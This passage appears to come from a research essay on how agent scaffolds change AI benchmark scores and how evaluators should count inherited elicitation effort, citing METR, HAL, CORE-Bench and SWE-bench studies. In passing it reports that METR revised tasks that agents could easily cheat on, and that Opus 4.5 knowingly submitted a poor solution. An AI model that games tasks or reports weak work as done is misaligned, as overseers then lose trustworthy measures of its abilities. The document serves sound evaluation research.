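Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that tests the same models with different scaffolds. They spent about $1,000 running several models with the few-shot scaffold on τ-bench's airline tasks. After the runs, they used an AI tool to search the logs for unusual behaviour and discovered that the file of examples contained actual test tasks. They discarded all the results from that scaffold.

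Kapoor and colleagues do not estimate how much the overlap raised the scores. The file they identified covers only τ-bench's airline tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the retail tasks. In the retail runs, none of the three models did better with the few-shot scaffold than with the ordinary tool-calling one. This is weak evidence about retail, because each model was tested on only 15 tasks, and it is not evidence about the airline tasks.

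A cumulative count of effort would include the time spent assembling those examples as elicitation. If the examples raised the score, that work would appear to have brought out more of the model's ability, when the examples had partly given it the answers.

### Does open reuse pay for itself?

Defenders of open reuse can reply that Kapoor and colleagues found the overlap because τ-bench's code was public. Public files later exposed errors in the Kapoor team's own leaderboard as well. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the published files of two leaderboards over a few days, without running any models. On the airline tasks, the grading code never ran on about half of one scaffold's attempts, and the software recorded all of those attempts as failures. Grading them properly raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu examined. Liu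 reported this and two other errors in September 2026, and the maintainers confirmed all three within five weeks. They added warnings to the leaderboard but left the old numbers in place.

Reuse also saves work. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, which their shared software reduced to hours. If each of the 71 SWE-bench submitters had needed a 40-hour week to build its own version of the test, they would have spent a combined 2,840 hours before improving any scaffolds. Some, including the individual developers who built on Moatless, might never have entered.

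The argument about savings is convincing, but the argument about bugs is weaker, because people can find errors in public code and still may not look for them. Kapoor and colleagues were unusually careful evaluators, yet they paid for the airline runs before noticing the problem. A team reusing the scaffold could probably have caught it in a few minutes by searching the examples for text from the test tasks. Until someone catches it, every team that uses the scaffold gets the same error, and their matching scores can look like independent confirmation.

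## Experiments that swap the scaffold and keep the model

The direct way to measure how many points a borrowed scaffold adds is to run one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. Leaderboard entries usually differ in both scaffold and model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Counting the hours spent on a scaffold doesn't measure its effect either, because the same effort can produce different gains. Researchers have run many same-model comparisons, and the results range from no measurable difference to a score nearly twice as high.

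### Claude Code and Codex against two general scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published a comparison of this kind in February 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. It normally runs models in one of two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. Some readers doubted its results because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better, given how much work had gone into them.

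| Scaffold | How it works | Model tested | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model takes an action, reads the result and repeats | Opus 4.5 | 8 million |
| Claude Code | A similar loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan | Opus 4.5 | 8 million |
| Triframe | Before each action, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions and several rate them; the scaffold carries out the top-rated action | GPT-5 | 16 million |
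| Codex | A simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files | GPT-5 | 16 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their scaffolds for their own models and gave the scaffolds much longer prompts than those of ReAct and Triframe, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. ReAct and Triframe were not tuned for a particular model family, although Triframe was first used with OpenAI's o1-preview.

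METR's researcher had to adapt existing wrappers that run Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect, adding messages about how many tokens remained and retries for requests that timed out. After the runs, the researcher read the records for tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Without this check, the scoring errors would have counted against the scaffolds.

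To see how much the results depended on chance, the researcher compared the time horizons in each of many random resamples of the data (bootstrap samples). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance alone would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is well short of statistical significance.

Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million and found almost the same time horizon.

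Nobody has published how many hours went into these four scaffolds, but Claude Code and Codex almost certainly took far more work than a ReAct loop. The extra work produced no measurable gain on these tasks. METR suggests that this is partly because people mostly use the two products interactively, checking on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

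The experiment could have missed a small advantage, and the commercial scaffolds could plausibly do somewhat better. The wrappers were still rough, and a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might have helped. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. Each commercial scaffold was also compared with whichever of ReAct and Triframe had seemed better for its model in preliminary tests (ReAct for Opus 4.5, Triframe for GPT-5). Still, earlier trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvements either.

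### A near-doubling on CORE-Bench

Two months earlier, the same model had produced a very different result in Claude Code. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's developers had been testing models on it with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Their December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports how the result changed when they switched to Claude Code.

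| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

The developers then checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, corrected several grading errors and removed an impossible task, which raised its score in Claude Code to 95%. That figure is not comparable with the 42%, which came from the uncorrected grader.

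They offer two possible explanations for the 36-point gap. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the first is right, some of the gain comes from work on the model, which no count of scaffold hours would include. If the second is right, the gap partly reflects how poorly CORE-Agent suits stronger models, and a bare loop might have scored nearly as well as Claude Code.

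Later evidence gives the second explanation some support. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how agents approached the same benchmark in different scaffolds. When they ran into a problem, some fixed it directly and others resorted to a rewrite. On 26 papers where agents tried both, direct fixes worked 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents chose direct fixes 82% of the time in Codex but only 49% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 also relied on reading images in 62% of cases in CORE-Agent, compared with 3% in Claude Code. CORE-Agent seems to have led capable models to use less effective methods.

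*AgencyBench* (2026) also offers some evidence for tuning. Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own agent kit than in a general scaffold. But GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which come from other companies, gained 10.6% and 8.6% from the same switch. Either the kit is better or, as the study suggests, those companies also trained their models to work with it. The comparison covered only ten scenarios, too few to tell which explanation is right.

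### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

CORE-Bench is one of nine benchmarks on the leaderboard. For the leaderboard's main study, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times with nine models, which cost about $40,000. They used specialised scaffolds from earlier research and wrote a "generalist" scaffold, which they tried on three of the benchmarks.

The specialised scaffolds usually scored higher. CORE-Agent beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. These results suggest that designing a scaffold for a particular kind of task can improve scores, although the specialised scaffolds may also have been tuned somewhat to the benchmarks themselves.

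The grading fault Liu found in the leaderboard's airline results also distorted a comparison of this kind. On tasks involving the airline's database, the generalist trailed a scaffold made for the benchmark by 13 points, but the two tied after regrading. Anyone who used the published scores to value the work on the specialised scaffold would have overstated its benefit on these tasks by 13 points.

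Large differences in cost also need careful interpretation, because agents may differ in both model and scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, in which one agent cost $1,577 and another cost $171, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold and the second used GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, so the models' prices and behavior contribute to the ninefold gap. Claude models were generally more accurate in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models were generally more accurate in SeeAct.

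Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models and found that a specialised scaffold could sometimes match the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compared the best accuracy available at each price in each scaffold, so the cheap result may come from one model and the expensive result from another. That would help to explain why the generalist was usually cheaper when the model stayed the same. Liu found that the leaderboard had recorded exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and the correct cost in 46. Errors of that size could turn a hundredfold difference into a fiftyfold one, but could not remove it.

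The same analysis concludes that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Gundlach and colleagues first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of each run, which together explained about half the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a separate effect for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

This method probably favours scaffolds. Better models tend to cost more, so the price already captures part of what the model contributes. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so scaffold effects can vary by benchmark, while each model has a single effect that has to fit all of them. The result is good evidence that scaffolds matter a great deal in this data, but weak evidence that they generally matter more than models.

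### Do models keep their order?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is

ρ = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

*S* is the variance in performance from differences between models that show up in both scaffolds. *D* is the variance from advantages that a model has in only one scaffold, plus random variation. A value of 1 means that changing the scaffold would not change the models' ranking, and a value near 0 means that the ranking in one scaffold is almost no help in predicting the ranking in another.

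The estimates for the leaderboard's nine benchmarks range from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench. With the existing scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10.

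The choice of scaffold can matter even when ρ is high. If a scaffold added 20 points to every model's score, the order would stay the same and so would ρ. CORE-Bench has the highest reliability of the nine, yet changing the scaffold there raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points. A high ρ offers some reassurance to an evaluator comparing models, but not to one assessing whether a model can do something dangerous.

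### Tests on software tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. In one of their examples, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of repairing software. They credit both scores to a leaderboard page from Morph (2026), a company that sells a search tool for coding agents.

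Morph takes the 45.9% from Scale AI, which ran the model on 731 tasks and gives a margin of error of 3.6 points. The 55.4% is not on Scale's public leaderboard, and the paper lists it without a margin. If it came from a run on the same tasks with a similar margin, the margin for the difference would be about 5 points (3.6 × √2), so luck would be unlikely to explain the 9.5-point gap. Different limits on the runs could still explain part of it, since Scale itself allowed some entries 50 turns and others 250.

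*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the test, offers a better-controlled comparison. It reports results for three models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, also provide tools for reading, searching and editing files. These extra tools added little or nothing to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six differences between scaffolds for these models was statistically significant, and it was just 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

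The scaffolds' effect on cost can be much larger. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with almost the same prompt and a 15-minute limit per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | About 842,000 |
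| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |

The pass rates differ by at most eight points, or four tasks, for either model. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn, which seems too low for an agent that sends its growing history back to the model each turn. OpenCode's is about 26,000 per turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that token accounting may contribute to the gap but consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

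Other tests also find that cost varies more than success. Morph describes a test in which a team at the research institute imec ran two models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Success rates differed by no more than eight points, but one model cost $22.80 in Codex and $45.00 in each of the other two. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the most extreme ratio. One model completed the same task with 17,416 tokens in one scaffold and 2.4 million in another, 139 times as many. The second run also connected to tools differently, and a single task is weak evidence of the usual difference.

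Scores on the main SWE-bench leaderboard appear to show much larger effects. For models that teams had entered with at least two scaffolds, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between each model's best and worst scores. When teams entered the same scaffold and model again later, the median gap was 5.4 points. One such pair rose from 198 solved issues to 314, probably because the team had changed the scaffold without changing its name. The 15.6-point gap also includes the effects of different budgets and numbers of attempts, which the teams chose.

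The gap between scaffolds may be shrinking as models improve. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot. Scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-SWE-agent was less than a point behind the best. If stronger models need less help on these tasks, the work put into an elaborate scaffold adds fewer points with each new model.

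### When new work beats a borrowed default

Starace predicted the same pattern for GAIA before running any tests, but it did not hold. The study compared the borrowed ReAct scaffold with two new ones. In the first, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the second, the model writes a complete plan and then follows it. Each of the five models had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones.

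On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart, excluding attempts affected by a software fault. With those attempts counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Opus 4.7 was the most capable of the three Anthropic models, yet it gained the most from the new scaffolds on these questions.

In that comparison, new scaffolds that took a modest amount of work beat a borrowed one by a wide margin. But the borrowed scaffold kept its original web browser, while the new ones had a web search tool and a text editor. Adding web search to the borrowed scaffold might have produced much of the gain, and would have taken far less time than designing a new one.

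Even a few sentences of scaffolding can be enough to improve a model's performance. In a 2026 case study of optimisation tasks, Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. The researchers told it that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on experimenting. They also replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it tried to finish, and passed on a summary of its work. Together, these changes roughly doubled performance. A more complex design, in which a manager divided the budget among several agents, did not help. Ordering the agent to keep working also helped little, and in 13 of 15 runs it eventually said it had run out of ideas or could not improve further.

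### Why the results conflict

The choice of baseline explains a lot of the disagreement. METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that suited Opus 4.5 and found no difference. The leaderboard's developers compared Claude Code with a scaffold whose instructions probably held the model back, and found a 36-point difference. Both results can be right. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates depend on the generalist scaffold they used for comparison, and that many of the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline with no tools.

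The type of task matters because it determines what the baseline lacks. A command line is enough for most software repairs, so further tools add little. An agent without a search tool lacks something essential for web tasks, which is why *Evo-Bench*'s bare loop did so badly on them. A scaffold that helps a person supervise an agent may add nothing in a test without a person.

Many of the experiments are also too small to settle anything. For two scaffolds with similar scores, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

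1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of them that only one of the two scaffolds solves. If *d* is 10%, the margin is about 9 points with 50 tasks and 2.5 points with 642, so an eight-point difference on 50 tasks could be luck. In Zhang and colleagues' τ-bench experiment, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points, but that is a difference of only four tasks, because the experiment used 15 tasks with one attempt at each.

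The fit between model and scaffold is harder to account for, because it can't be predicted from either one alone. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but lowered Opus 4.1's, although the same company made all three. An average over many models would hide this difference, and a result from an older model may not hold for a newer one.

### How much weight inherited hours deserve

On tasks like METR's, Opus 4.5 would probably do about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code. So if an evaluator tests the model in Claude Code and it fails, the replacement count is a better guide to how hard the evaluator tried than all the work behind Claude Code, which would make the elicitation look more thorough than it was.

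Inherited hours therefore deserve little weight until someone has shown that the scaffold beats a simple one with the same model on similar tasks. A team can check this by running about 100 tasks in a bare loop, in the borrowed scaffold and, if possible, in the scaffold made by the model's developer. With *d* at 10%, the margin would be about 6 points, which is too wide to detect small gains but narrow enough to catch a problem like CORE-Agent's. If the bare loop scores higher, the borrowed scaffold is hurting performance, and the team should find out why before it reports any score.

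To rule out a dangerous ability, the team should use the scaffold that scores highest and then rerun it on different tasks, since the top score in a small comparison is often partly due to luck. A low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability if another scaffold might add 36 points. Adapting a second scaffold may take only a few days, and the team could learn more from trying it than from adding thousands of inherited hours to the count.

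Scores alone can understate the value of borrowed work, because some of it makes an agent cheaper to run. If two scaffolds solve the same share of tasks but the second uses a tenth of the tokens, someone with a fixed budget can make ten times as many attempts with the second. For a criminal group with little money, those extra attempts could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

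## Reusing one scaffold across successive models

A scaffold that helps one model may do little for the next, and new models arrive every few months. Evaluators still tend to keep their scaffolds, because rebuilding them for each model would take longer and make scores harder to compare. Public records from METR and the developers of SWE-agent show how well their older work lasted.

### What METR kept and what it replaced

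METR wrote its own evaluation framework, Vivaria, in 2023 and used it with two scaffolds, Triframe and Modular, for most of its time-horizon tests. It built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Modular was a simple loop, which METR describes as very similar to the ReAct scaffold that later replaced it.

In January 2026, METR switched its published estimates from Vivaria to Inspect and revised its tasks at the same time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the figures for tasks and models in this table.

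| Part | Before | After | What METR did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Vivaria | Inspect | Replaced its own code with AISI's |
| Simple scaffold | Modular | ReAct | Replaced the code but kept nearly the same design |
| Elaborate scaffold | Triframe | Triframe | Carried it over to the new framework |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 | Kept 102 unchanged, revised 53, removed 15, added 73 |
| Estimates | 33 models | 14 models | Estimated the 14 again |

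METR stopped using Vivaria's code, but this did not necessarily lower any model's score, because a framework only runs the tests. METR kept most of the tasks and revised a third of those. It usually revised or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or agents could easily cheat.

Results for older models were the hardest to carry over to the new framework. METR did not re-estimate 19 models, some because their developers had withdrawn them and others because they had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls, so adaptation can also mean getting an old model to work with a new scaffold. METR built Triframe for o1-preview but has no estimate for it from the new framework, because METR had run the model on the new tasks only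 in Vivaria before OpenAI retired it.

To see how much the change of software mattered by itself, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
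| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

These horizons have wide margins of error, so METR also compared each model's scores task by task. It found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and takes this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or its prompts. There is only thin evidence that Vivaria favoured OpenAI models in general. GPT-4o and o3 are the only OpenAI models of the five, and METR had built one of its Vivaria scaffolds for an OpenAI model, but on the revised tasks o3's horizon was slightly longer in Inspect than in Vivaria (119 minutes against 116).

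METR's preliminary runs with newer models raise the same suspicion, since GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. The METR researcher who reported this thinks Triframe is optimised for reasoning models in general, not for OpenAI's in particular. But Opus 4.5 can also reason at length, and it did better without Triframe. A scaffold tuned on one company's model may well favour that company's other models, though two preliminary comparisons can't establish this.

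METR now chooses a scaffold for each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks. They pick a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The process takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. METR said in February 2026 that it made most of its measurements with Triframe and ReAct, so neighbouring points on its time-horizon graph can come from different scaffolds.

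The tasks have become outdated faster than the scaffolds. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities in AI research and development were getting harder to measure. A simple loop can run long tasks as easily as short ones, but people still have to write the longer tasks.

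A model's developer can also make an old scaffold less useful by changing how outsiders access the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the interface it used had no setting for requesting several answers to one prompt, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the allowance to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used until then, although the model improved only modestly beyond 5 million. This change would hardly appear in a log of hours.

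### From SWE-agent to a hundred lines

SWE-agent's developers spent more than a year on their scaffold. In July 2025 they released a much smaller one, mini-SWE-agent, to find out how simple a coding agent could be and still score close to the best agents. The smaller scaffold runs a simple loop and gives the model only a command line.

With Claude Sonnet 4, this loop resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in a scaffold it never released, and SWE-agent had reached 66.6% by about that time. SWE-agent's developers wrote that they were stunned by how little performance the small system lost.

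The 100 lines of Python usually cited for mini-SWE-agent are only its central part. About 100 more lines connect it to a model, set up the working environment and start a run, and the scaffold reaches most companies' models through LiteLLM, a library that other people maintain. A strict cumulative count would also have to include the command line, whose search and editing programs people have been improving for decades, but that total wouldn't be very informative. It seems sensible to count only the parts that someone built or adapted for use with models.

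The year spent on SWE-agent was worthwhile because the scaffold far outscored the Princeton group's earlier program in 2024, and its developers learned from it which parts they could try leaving out. But an evaluator who reused SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 would have inherited more than a year of work to score perhaps a point or two higher than with a hundred-line scaffold.

SWE-agent's developers later reported that mini-SWE-agent reached 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the nine-point rise presumably came from the model, but the scaffold also changed. Its developers warned users that version 2.0 would break some existing programs, and SWE-agent's description of version 2.3.0 lists support for two styles of model interface and for models that alternate between reasoning and acting. A team that has used the same minimal scaffold for a year should therefore record which version it ran.

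SWE-bench's organisers use mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard called Bash Only, which gives every model the same loop and no tools except Bash, a common command-line program. Models were hard to compare on the older leaderboards because the leading entries ranged from simple loops to systems that wrote and reviewed many patches.

By November 2026, SWE-bench was showing Bash Only as the default view of Verified, which changes what a typical score on the board means. TRAE's 75.2% in July 2025 came from a scaffold that wrote several patches and used an agent to choose among them. Gemini 3 Pro got almost the same score with a command line. A graph of the two scores would show almost no progress, even though the second required far less elicitation.

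Verified can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but it ranks the leaders poorly. If two models get different results on 10% of the 500 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 2.8 points. With that margin, Verified can distinguish Sonnet 4 from Gemini 3 Pro but can't rank two models a point apart. Newer models presumably score above 74%, so they have fewer tasks left on which to differ, and some of those tasks may be faulty.

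Even when recent agents' patches pass the tests, project maintainers would not accept roughly half of them, according to a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*. In May 2026, the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which requires models to write substantial programs from scratch.

### Work that moved into the weights

SWE-agent's developers attribute the success of their small scaffold to a change in how companies train models. In 2024, companies trained models mainly to chat, so people who wanted an agent had to build elaborate scaffolding around them. By 2025, companies were training models specifically to work as coding agents.

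One common way to do this is reinforcement learning. A company runs the model on thousands of tasks inside a scaffold, checks the results automatically, and adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model learns to look at a file before editing it, to run the tests afterwards, and to try something else when a command fails. Before such training, people put the same advice into prompts or wrote special commands that prevented these mistakes.

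The explanation is plausible and fits the narrowing gap between scaffolds on SWE-bench. But over the same period, models also became more capable in general and could read much longer records of their own work. A direct test would run GPT-4 and Sonnet 4 in both SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. If the explanation is right, SWE-agent should score many points higher than mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4, but almost no higher with Sonnet 4. General improvement could produce the same result, though. Separating it from the effect of agent training would require two versions of one model, with and without that training, which probably only the companies that train the models have.

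Training can replace some parts of a scaffold much more easily than others. A model can learn to plan, so a prompt that tells it to plan loses its value, and it can learn to write valid tool calls, so a lenient interpreter has less to repair. But no training will let a model search the web if the scaffold doesn't connect it. An evaluator deciding which hours of inherited work still count can ask whether each part of the scaffold makes up for a weakness in older models or gives access to something the model cannot reach alone.

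People also spend many hours on agent training, building practice tasks, writing automatic graders and improving the scaffold in which the model trains. None of the four counts includes those hours, because elicitation begins after training and the model is being tested, not borrowed. This boundary is reasonable, but it makes comparisons over time misleading. If an evaluator spent 500 hours on elicitation in 2024 and 50 in 2026, more total work may still have gone into the 2026 model's behaviour as an agent, because the company that built it did that work during training.

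A scaffold's contribution is harder to separate from the model's when the model was trained on a public scaffold's output. Nebius AI, for example, trained models on SWE-agent's successful runs. If someone now tests one of those models in a bare loop, the loop will contain no SWE-agent code, but the model will still behave in ways it learned from those runs. The hours spent building SWE-agent helped produce the score, but inspecting the evaluator's software would not reveal this. Outsiders usually cannot find out which scaffold a company used when training a commercial model.

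A model sometimes does best in its own company's scaffold, as Opus 4.5 did in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but not always. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold and at less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex. The two sets of tasks differed somewhat, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different ways of working.

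Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* has a milder example. In this test, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and the leaderboard lists each result as the share of a gap closed. Kimi K3's best result closed 52.2% of the gap in Prime Intellect's own scaffold and 45.8% in kimi-code, the scaffold from Kimi's developer. Because these are best results, luck could account for some of the difference, and the two scaffolds' results had been almost equal after 24 hours.

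An evaluator can ask the company what it knows about elicitation. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR treated this as an assumption and did not verify it. Such a statement includes no count of hours, but it may be more useful than one for judging whether a low score is reassuring, because it concerns methods that METR might have missed.

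### One scaffold, four models

Suppose a team spends 400 hours building a scaffold for model A and then reuses it for three later models, B, C and D. For each later model, the team inherits all its earlier work, and its only new effort is adapting the scaffold. The "hours to rebuild" are the time someone would need today to replace the inherited parts with others that work equally well for that model. The numbers are invented.

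| Model | Score in a bare loop | Score in the scaffold | Adaptation hours | Cumulative effort | Hours to rebuild | Replacement effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 10 | 410 | 150 | 160 |
| B | 45% | 57% | 30 | 440 | 90 | 120 |
| C | 62% | 67% | 60 | 500 | 40 | 100 |
| D | 75% | 76% | 100 | 600 | 10 | 110 |

Cumulative effort rises from 410 hours to 600, while the scaffold's benefit falls from 20 points to one. If the team cites 600 hours as evidence that it tried hard to bring out model D's abilities, it will mislead readers. An amortised count would assign 100 of the original 400 hours to each evaluation, even though model A got most of the benefit.

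Replacement effort is a better measure, but it also doesn't show how much of the work is maintenance. It stays near 100 hours for the last three models because adaptation takes more time as rebuilding takes less. In the evaluation of model D, the team honestly reported 100 hours of fresh effort, but most of that time went into keeping an old scaffold working, and the result was one point higher than a bare loop would have scored. The team might have learned more by starting from the bare loop and spending the 100 hours on whatever model D still could not do.

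The team could have discovered this with little effort by running each new model in the bare loop before adapting anything. A 12-point advantage with model B justifies 30 hours of repairs, but it is less clear that five points with model C justify 60 hours, and the answer depends on what else the team could try.

Fit does not have to fall steadily. If the scaffold mainly provided a web browser, model D might need it as much as model A did. Fit can also become negative, as it probably did for stronger models in CORE-Agent. The hours to rebuild would then be zero, since a bare loop would do better than the borrowed parts.

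### Comparable scores or best scores

The four models also show that measured progress depends on which scaffold is held fixed. From model A to model D, the score rises by 45 points in the bare loop and by 26 in the team's scaffold. Progress looks faster in the bare loop because model A performed far below its capability there, while the team's scaffold already supplied much of what later models learned in training.

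Which figure is better depends on the purpose. The 45 points are more useful for studying what companies have managed to train into their models, and the 26 for estimating how much more a well-equipped user can do with model D than with model A. Bash Only serves the first purpose, as its organisers intended.

A minimal scaffold may not stay neutral between companies, either. SWE-agent's developers recommend mini-SWE-agent for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for testing. A company that trains its models with mini-SWE-agent or a similar scaffold will have an advantage on Bash Only over a company that trains its models with special editing tools, even though every model is tested with the same software.

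Critics of fixed scaffolds worry most that these will fall behind the tools people use. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 essay, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and faults METR for not testing them. But METR had already tested both products and found no clear advantage on its tasks. The critics could still be right about everyday use, where a person works alongside the agent. However, their main example is November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, so it is hard to tell whether people were noticing the new model or the update.

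Choosing the best scaffold for each model, as METR does, reduces the risk of under-eliciting new models but makes the trend harder to interpret. A longer horizon might come from a better model or from a better choice of scaffold.

Older models can score lower when evaluators change the setup. METR's revised estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4, and 55% higher for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and found only a small effect from the move to Inspect. Still, if a new setup suits recent models better than old ones, rerunning the old models in it will make progress look faster than it was. Evaluators can check for this by running several models in both setups, as METR did with five, and should include some old ones.

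For most teams, the practical arrangement is to run every model in one simple scaffold, recording its version, and to also run the newest model in the best scaffold they can find. The simple runs take little work and keep results comparable across models. The newest model gets the extra work because decisions about its release or safeguards are usually still open. If a team can do only one of the two and wants to rule out a dangerous ability, it should use the best scaffold and accept that the result won't be comparable with earlier ones, because underestimating the newest model could lead to a bad decision before anyone has time to correct the error.

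## What evaluation reports say about borrowed work

Readers can judge a borrowed scaffold only if the evaluators publish which version they used, where it came from and what they changed. Since 2024, several organisations have advised evaluators on what to report, and their advice covers a scaffold's settings much better than its history. Lists from OpenAI, an international network of governments and a group of academic researchers all omit the hours people spent on a component before the evaluators borrowed it.

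### Early guidance

In 2024, METR drafted guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities. Under these guidelines, evaluators should use the best scaffold and tools available, including at least a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to read at once. If they have several versions of a scaffold, they should run the strongest, or a selection they can justify. At the end, they should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and so do not expect another team to do much better.

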